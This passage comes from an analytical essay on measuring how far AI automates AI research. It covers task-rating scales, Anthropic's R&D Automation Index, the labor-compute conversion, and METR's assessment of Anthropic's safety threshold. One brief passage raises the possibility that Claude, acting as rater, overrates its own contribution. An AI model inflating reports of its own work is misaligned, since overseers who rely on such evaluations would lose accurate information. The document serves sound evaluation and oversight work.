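Anthropic's success-rate adjustment is only a partial answer, because the success rate comes from the same conversations as the speedup. If Claude succeeded at every memo in the example, the adjustment would change nothing. A better test would be to ask a sample of secretaries to list everything they did under the entry in a typical week before AI, and then time that work with and without AI.

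### Cost shares that shrink

A task's wage-bill weight changes as AI speeds the task up. When σ is below 1, people don't increase their use of the task enough to offset its lower cost, so its share of total cost falls. The table shows this change for tasks that start at 11% of the wage bill, assuming σ is 0.3 and people are free to shift their time.

| Speedup on the tasks | Their share of cost afterwards | Gain in productivity |
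|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0% |
| 2x | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| 5x | 3.9% | 12% |
| 100x | 0.5% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 18% |

The first doubling in speed adds 6.4%. Going from 100x to 200x adds less than 0.3%, because by then the tasks account for almost none of the cost.

A forecaster therefore has to specify which date the weights come from. The share automated is a fraction of pre-AI work, so it needs pre-AI weights. Using the weights from after a 5x speedup would give the share of work affected by AI as 3.9% instead of 11%. But predicting the gain from a slightly better model requires current weights, because the old weights would overstate that gain almost threefold.

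In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of economic growth on this effect. They call tasks weak links because each one is essential, so the scarcest ones limit total output. They set σ to 0.3. In their model, σ cannot exceed the elasticity between capital and labor, which most estimates put below 1.

Their best evidence that σ is low comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year throughout.

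The same effect appears in the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. The tasks machines do have become cheap, so people still earn more than half of all income from the remaining fifth of tasks.

The 81% is much less certain than the income shares. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks and label each as automated or not in each decade. They infer from the results that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their own tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that lower limit drops to 0.1 points, and the main evidence for their account of past growth nearly disappears.

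### What unlimited automation would add

Jones and Tonetti use cost shares to calculate the gain if AI did some set of tasks with unlimited productivity. If those tasks now make up a share s of GDP,

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ were 0.5, and by about 0.9% at their preferred σ of 0.3. All the work that someone could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by 50% if σ were 0.5, and by a little under 20% if σ were 0.3.

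These figures are low partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the automated work contribute nothing afterwards. With a σ of 0, the formula gives no gain, while Amdahl's law gives 50% for automating a third of the work because it assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining work. If the displaced workers and the equipment they needed could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). Unlimited cognitive work would then raise GDP by up to 78% with a σ of 0.3.

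The true gain is probably between 20% and 78%, since a displaced analyst can't quickly become an electrician. It is finite either way, which supports Jones and Tonetti's main point. But its size depends at least as much on how easily people change jobs as on how much work AI automates.

### Growth estimates from 2026

Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move to the remaining tasks, and lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people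 must always do some of the essential tasks.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. If that is right, forecasters can't assume that growth is proportional to the share of work automated. Going from 10% to 20% automated may add little growth, while automating the last few percent could add more than all the earlier automation combined.

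Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. But the timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because weak links may constrain growth less than Jones thinks and automation may come earlier than in even his fastest scenario. Jones based that scenario's speed on the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, so it can't rule out faster automation by AI systems that do more of the research themselves.

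Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, study bottlenecks between industries, which Anthropic's bounds leave out. They combine projected gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Industries that benefit little from AI could hold back total growth as they take up a larger share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. In their projections, this effect is small if consumers readily switch between industries' products or if workers and capital can move freely.

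The table converts Anthropic's estimates to TFP by multiplying them by labor's 60% share, which makes them easier to compare with the others. It also includes an estimate by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices, according to Jones and Tonetti.

| Estimate | Added TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Arnon, at the peak in the early 2030s | 0.2 |
| Anthropic, σ = 0.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
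| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 |
| Anthropic, σ = 1 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, σ = 1.5 | 1.3–1.6 |

Anthropic's figures hold AI at the level of its 2025 models for the whole decade, and Acemoglu's are based on trials of even older ones. Models have improved greatly since. A forecaster who updates the time saved on each task should also update the share of work affected, because better models mostly add to growth by doing tasks that earlier ones couldn't. With a σ of 0.3 and a fivefold speedup, doubling the affected share from 11% to 22% raises the gain from 12% to 26%, while doubling the speedup on the original 11% raises it only to 14%.

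## Rating tasks directly and checking the result against uplift

Forecasters can also estimate the share of work automated without measuring a speedup. They list a job's tasks, rate how much of each one AI does, and add up the weights of the tasks rated at or above a cutoff. This avoids guessing k or σ, but the result depends on the task list, the raters and the cutoff.

### A task list for AI research

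O*NET's task descriptions are too coarse for rating AI research tasks directly. Its closest occupation to a researcher at a leading AI lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so a single rating would have to average over tasks as different as fixing a small bug and designing a cluster.

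Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks for AI research alone, grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping computer clusters healthy and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that needs research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI will do this work.

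Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks, and a person directs it closely and joins the pieces |
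| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A list like this helps in interpreting test results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic had fixed the goal and the scoring in advance, so the result is a reason to raise the rating for optimizing code but not the rating for deciding what to optimize.

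Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The percentage of listed tasks that AI has automated could also mislead readers about how close AI is to doing research alone. Some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may never need automating if AI systems share results in other ways. And if AI makes progress by methods unlike those of human researchers, a list of human tasks would not include that progress.

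### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate its own research. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned its level on the scale.

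By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it autonomously. Over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, so at least 64% was at "collaborates" itself.

IT之家's account doesn't include the weights Anthropic gave the tasks, and the meaning of the 26% depends on them. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would mean that Claude leads about 98 of them, regardless of how many hours each takes. If each sampled task counted equally, categories that leave many written records would count for more.

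The sample also reflects what people worked on in July 2026, when they already had AI. Suppose a team used to do 100 tasks a month, 10 of which were writing scripts. Claude now leads the script writing, and the team asks for 32 scripts while doing the other 90 tasks as before. Claude leads 26% of the current tasks (32 of 122), but the share automated is only 10% (10 of the original 100).

Tasks can also drop out of the records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers may not report gains on a task they no longer consider part of their job. Staff may similarly stop writing about work that Claude has taken over completely. That would make the index too low and could partly explain why it showed no autonomous work.

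### Claude as the rater

Claude could overrate its own contribution, or underrate it if staff write more about the times they had to step in. To check the index, outsiders would need a common method across companies, and a third party or another company's model to verify the Claude judge, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor metrics like this one. An easier first step would be for the engineers who did the work to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

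Performance tests can back up some ratings. For example, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. This is some evidence that Claude is getting better at steering research, but Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. Claude also judged the suggestions, so the test can't rule out a bias that Claude models share.

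### Tasks that cross a level together

At least 64% of the work is one level below "leads", so a modest improvement in AI could move much of it up at once. Suppose each task has an underlying score on the scale, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Claude leads every task that scores above 4. Raising the average score from 3.07 to 3.74 would then raise the share of tasks Claude leads from 1% to 26%. With an average of 3.74, 97% of tasks would also score above 3 and almost none above 5, which fits Anthropic's results for August.

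In this example, the share rises from 1% to 26% when AI improves by only two-thirds of a level. Another improvement of the same size would take it to 85%. The index would appear to rise suddenly even though AI had improved steadily.

The index would also be very sensitive to how strict the rater is. If Claude rated every task a fifth of a level too high or too low, a true share of 26% would come out as 44% or 13%.

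The bell curve is invented, and the real tasks may not move up together. Many tasks may be rated "collaborates" because a person has to decide which results to trust, and the share could stall if AI doesn't get better at that. Averaging the levels instead of using a cutoff wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows whether going from level 3 to level 4 saves as much time as going from level 2 to level 3.

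### Converting the ratings into an uplift

Amdahl's law converts the ratings into an overall speedup that can be compared with measured uplift. If AI had sped up only the 26%, and that work took no human time, the overall speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35.

This leaves out the help people get on everything else. Including it requires a speedup for each level, which the ratings don't provide. Suppose people are 10 times as fast on the tasks Claude leads, twice as fast on the collaborative ones, and no faster on the last 10%. These speedups are assumptions, not measurements. They give

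1 ÷ (0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10) ≈ 2.2

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumed speedup on led tasks | Assumed speedup on collaborative tasks | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.5x | 1.8 |
| 10x | 2x | 2.2 |
| 10x | 3x | 2.9 |
| 5x | 2x | 2.1 |
| No human time needed | 2x | 2.4 |

The uplift estimate depends most on the speedup on collaborative tasks, because they make up most of the work. The estimate changes little whether supervising Claude on a task it leads takes a fifth of the original time or none. Someone estimating uplift would learn more from timing people on a sample of the collaborative tasks than from the 26% figure, which attracted the most attention.

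The growth of the index predicts the growth of uplift just as poorly. If 90% of the work had already been at "collaborates" or above in February, with 1% led by Claude, the same assumptions would give a February speedup of 1.8. By August, the share led by Claude would have risen 26-fold and the speedup by about a fifth.

The 2.2 falls between two estimates that METR researchers made from Anthropic's code output, Rush's 1.6 and Kwa's 2.5. This is weak support, since slightly different assumptions would have produced a match with either one. METR's finding that the pace of model improvement doubled at Anthropic can't be used to check the 2.2 either, because it measures progress rather than labor.

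Anthropic's staff poll is harder to reconcile with the index. In March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. In the index, Claude led less than 1% of the work a month earlier. Even if another 89% was already collaborative, people would have had to do those tasks about 6 times as fast to reach 4x overall. That seems too high for work in which a person directs the AI closely and puts the pieces together, and Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower.

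The gap would make sense if the respondents were thinking of the work they do now, as METR suspects. Suppose the August percentages are shares of the hours people spend now, rather than the hours the old work took. With the same assumed speedups, a current hour of work would have taken 0.26 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.10, or about 4.0 hours, without AI. So the same ratings and speedups are consistent with an uplift of 2.2 on old tasks or 4.0 on new ones, depending on how the index weights tasks.

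### The share of code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is also a direct measure of automation, but it covers only coding and weights that work by lines of code. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and above 80% in May 2026. According to a securities filing that TecStudio covered, it was above 90% in September. The Decoder had already used "over 90%" in its headline about the report with the May figure. The 80% and 90% figures probably differ in whether they count scripts that nobody merges.

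If AI writes 90% of code and that figure is treated as a share of work, Amdahl's law gives a 10x speedup. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Amodei claimed the same gain for teams at Anthropic and its customers in 2025. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed that engineers would get less than 2x from having AI write 90% of their code. His main reason is that AI lets people easily generate lots of very low-value code, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. AI's share may also be higher because staff use it as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it and to test their own company's product.

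For the programmer who kept writing 1,000 lines a week by hand while AI added 9,000, the AI share of lines is 90% regardless of what the AI lines are worth, but the gain in value varies widely. If an AI line is worth a fraction v of a human one, the value of the programmer's code is 1 + 9v times what it was. That is 1.45 times if v is 5%, 2 times if v is about 11%, and 10 times if v is 100%.

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that developers remain responsible for the quality of the code they merge. If AI wrote 90% of merged code, the reader would have been surprised by a gain below about 4x. In the example, a 4x gain requires AI lines to be worth a third as much as human ones. The objection is somewhat stronger now, since many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code. But well-written code can still have little value, like a polished dashboard that nobody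 would have paid an engineer to build. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it used to take 30% of their time and AI now does 90% of it with no human involvement, they do the old work only 1.37 times as fast.

People may not be writing less code themselves even if Claude's share is high. With 8 times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024, a Claude share of 80% would mean that each engineer wrote 1.6 times as much by hand as before. They would be writing less by hand only if Claude's share were above 87.5%.

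### Tracking researchers' time and labs' spending

In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation. Two of them could help check a set of task ratings.

**Time allocation** would come from software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens. It would separate time spent on ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, from time spent prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging its behavior. Chan and colleagues consider a shift from the first to the second strong evidence of automation. The records could also replace the assumed speedups in the cross-check if researchers logged the same kinds of task with and without AI. Records that went back far enough would also supply the coding shares needed to calculate σ.

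But time spent working with AI can fall as automation advances. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding. Collaborating with AI might take 12 hours of prompting and reviewing, while supervising an AI that leads the work might take 3. If the AI became autonomous, the researcher would spend no time on coding. A low number of hours with AI could therefore mean that AI does hardly any of the coding or nearly all of it. To tell which, a forecaster would need to know how many hours the researcher still spends coding by hand.

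The software also wouldn't record thinking done away from the screen or show that an hour of reviewing AI output can be more tiring than an hour of coding. The time spent on each task can change for other reasons, such as a change in company priorities. Staff may also object to the monitoring.

**Capital share** is spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. Chan and colleagues expect it to be relatively easy for companies to track, and suggest that governments collect it confidentially. A rising share could mean that a lab is replacing staff with AI, but the share can also rise for other reasons. A lab that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget just to train larger models, the share rises to 89% without AI taking over any tasks.

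The capital share can also stay nearly flat while automation advances, as capital's share of income did in Jones and Tonetti's estimates for US business. The same could happen at AI labs if the remaining staff become more valuable and earn more. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about headcount, which could hold steady or even grow as long as research still needs people for some tasks.

They also propose splitting the computing budget by use, which would make the capital share more informative. If AI is taking over researchers' work, more of the computing power should go to running models inside the company. A forecaster would still need to separate the agents that do research from those that write product code or answer customers.

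## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Anthropic's task ratings are consistent with researchers doing their old work 2.2 times as fast. The company's models would still improve less than 2.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on the company's chips, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Some of the improvement also comes from training models with more computing power each year, which would continue even if researchers worked no faster.

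Suppose a researcher takes two days to program an experiment, which then runs for two days. If AI cuts the programming to half a day, each round takes two and a half days instead of four, so the researcher completes experiments 1.6 times as fast. Programming several experiments at once would help further, but only if idle chips are available. At a lab whose chips are always busy, faster programming only lengthens the queue, unless the researcher also chooses better experiments or makes them smaller.

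### The labor-and-compute formula

In the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's 4x survey result, Greenblatt gives a rough formula for AI R&D, which here means the search for better algorithms and training methods:

pace of AI R&D = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so a lab with staff four times as fast and four times the compute for experiments would make discoveries four times as fast. If only the staff speed up, it would make discoveries about 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55).

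Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which gives

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × pace of AI R&D + 1/3

A serial labor acceleration of 4x therefore makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of AI progress requires AI R&D to run 2.5 times as fast, which takes a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3x.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible.

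| Exponent on labor | AI R&D with 4x labor | AI progress with 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.35x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.65x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The split between algorithms and training runs has a smaller effect, though not a trivial one. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a 7.4x researcher speedup if algorithms accounted for half of progress, and 3.5x if they accounted for all of it.

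The formula has the Cobb-Douglas form, in which faster staff always help, however scarce compute is. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about 30x. It also gives the pace at only one moment and doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

### The dispute over Anthropic's survey

Anthropic must make this conversion because its surveys measure productivity, while its safety threshold is based on a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version of the threshold, the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

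In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported widely varying productivity gains from Mythos Preview, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic concluded that the overall pace of progress was well short of doubling, and estimated that doubling it would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate if "uplift" means serial labor acceleration. Under his formula, a 40x acceleration makes AI progress 5.4 times as fast, and even with an exponent of 0.3 it makes progress about 2.4 times as fast. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's timelines model would require only about 8x for a doubling.

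Greenblatt agreed that progress hadn't doubled, but for a different reason. He thought serial labor acceleration was only about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. His formula converts 1.55x into AI progress 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic started from a higher uplift than Greenblatt but used a conversion that shrinks it much more. Applying Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic's 4x uplift would have put Anthropic close to its threshold.

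Anthropic also argued that any speedup AI had already caused came from earlier models, so it was not evidence about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt calls this reasoning backward, because if weaker models can speed up research a lot, a stronger one should do so even more.

METR's criticism, published in May, concerned an earlier survey about Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on evidence other than the survey,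 including its own tests of the model.

By August, Anthropic had moved closer to its threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its new risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

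None of these methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so treating 1.97 as evidence that the threshold had not been crossed would be misleading.

 

In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR's assessment measured the pace of progress directly, so it didn't depend on converting a survey answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

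The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explain that the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

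METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

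According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit, so a scale that puts the hardest benchmarks further apart makes recent gains look larger.

METR offers two possible reasons why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. The earlier scores may have been too low for Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

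Mowshowitz says data on unreleased models raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7x in an earlier system card to 1.9x. Mowshowitz also thinks the data rule out the argument, still possible from public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed. METR saw the unreleased models' scores but didn't ask to try the models.

The overall judgment also rests on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and the team was not unanimous. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

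### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The interviews give mixed evidence. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also learned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But staff described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

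In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji to estimate how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work, and the average was about 12x. METR treats this as very loose evidence. If the 12x were a serial labor acceleration, AI progress would be 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, well above what METR measured from all causes combined. Staff may instead have estimated how long their current tasks would take by hand, which usually gives a higher number than serial labor acceleration.

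Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Among other things, METR couldn't describe important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

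METR disclosed further reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

### Responses to the assessment

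Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This conclusion depends partly on how one reads the policy. The threshold is relative to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the company had earlier sustained a rate 20% higher, 1.9x would become about 1.6x. It is also unclear whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

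According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and thought the labs had been saying the same thing for some time.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers the most serious alternative explanation, that Anthropic's recent speedup may be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI made earlier. In the public version of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

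This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's 80% figure for October 2026. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't settle whether AI contributed to it, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. A further speedup at Anthropic without a new training method would be better evidence that AI contributed.

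The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of models Anthropic later made public, in which case the graph contains fewer independent data points than it seems to.

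*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on research acceleration as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI use far more AI than they did in July, and lines of code per contributor have risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly leveled off. If AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. The leveling off doesn't show that progress at OpenAI is flat, because researchers could be short of compute, as in the queue example, or could be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

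### Working backwards to a share automated

A forecaster can run the whole conversion in reverse, from the pace METR measured to a share of work automated. The following calculation illustrates this and is not an estimate by METR or Greenblatt.

1. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, so the extra pace is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times as fast.
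2. If larger training runs still contribute a third of the old pace, AI R&D must be going (1.72 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 2.08 times as fast.
3. With an exponent of 0.55, this takes a serial labor acceleration of 2.08^(1/0.55), or about 3.8x.
4. Amdahl's law, with automated tasks taking no human time, gives a share automated of 1 − 1/3.8, or 74%.

If parallel labor acceleration is the square of serial acceleration, Anthropic would need about 14 times as many staff to do as well without AI. Putting 14 into Amdahl's law instead of 3.8 gives an automated share of work of 93%.

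The table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Pace due to AI alone | Serial labor acceleration | Share from serial | Share from parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7x | 3.8x | 74% | 93% |
| Total pace of 1.4x | 1.3x | 2.0x | 51% | 76% |
| Total pace of 3x | 2.6x | 9.3x | 89% | 99% |
| AI accounts for half of the extra pace | 1.45x | 2.6x | 61% | 85% |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 1.7x | 11x | 91% | 99% |
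| Exponent of 0.7 | 1.7x | 2.8x | 65% | 88% |

The calculation also assumes that AECI points measure the same kind of progress as Greenblatt's formula. And it combines an average pace since October 2025 with an estimate of AI's contribution in October 2026, when that contribution was probably higher than it had been for most of the year.

Cotra's own backward calculation gives a higher labor acceleration. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. She then treats labor and compute as equally important, an exponent of 0.5, so researchers must be 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast. She raises this to perhaps 10 times for today, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster. Suppose a lab previously had to double its research effort each year to keep up its pace. To sustain twice that pace, it must quadruple its effort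 each year, and its usual growth in staff and compute supplies only a doubling. AI has to supply the rest, so its uplift must keep rising even if progress doesn't speed up further.

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x from the Slack polls. But her estimate is very uncertain, and people voting on their own speed at work probably weren't estimating serial labor acceleration.

Compute could limit researchers more sharply than either calculation allows. In a CES version of Greenblatt's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labor and compute, even infinitely fast staff could make AI R&D only 2.2 times as fast. Reaching 2.08 times would require a serial labor acceleration of about 18x. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling is 1.4 times, so 2.08 would be impossible. Without giving these figures, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if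 labor has already roughly doubled the pace, the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks are wrong, although compute could still become a bottleneck later. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottlenecks holding back progress, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Why the ratings give a much smaller share

Anthropic's own ratings had Claude leading only about 26% of the company's research work in August, whereas the backward calculation gives 74% or 93%. The 93% is AI's share of the enlarged team's labor if AI is worth 13 extra people for each employee. It isn't a share of the old work, because much of that labor goes into work that nobody would have done before. Amdahl's law also compares times, not numbers of staff.

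The 74% figure includes time saved on work where AI only helps, as if that work were automated. Suppose people are 10 times as fast on the 26% of work that Claude leads, 4.6 times as fast on the 64% where it collaborates, and no faster on the rest. Overall, they would be 3.8 times as fast, and AI would have saved 74% of their hours while leading only 26% of the work. A speedup of 4.6 seems high for tasks where a person still closely directs the AI, so counting help as automation probably explains only part of the gap between 26% and 74%.

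Another part comes from using a measure of value in a formula meant for time on old tasks. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. A serial labor acceleration of 3.8x would then mean that they code about 14 times as fast. Their old tasks would take 47% less time, and the share automated couldn't exceed 50%, since coding used to take only half their time.

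Timing makes the gap harder to explain. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and research takes time to show up in a finished model. Much of the progress METR measured therefore comes from research done in months when Claude led very little of it. If AI was already responsible for most of the speedup then, it must have done so mainly by helping people with work they still directed.

The inputs to the backward calculation may also be too high. Run forwards, Greenblatt's formula converts the 2.2x that fits the task ratings into AI progress that is about 1.36 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the total increase in pace, progress would be 1.45 times as fast overall. That is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9x, but close to the 1.4x it found when it included models from all developers.

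## Projecting uplift forward to full automation

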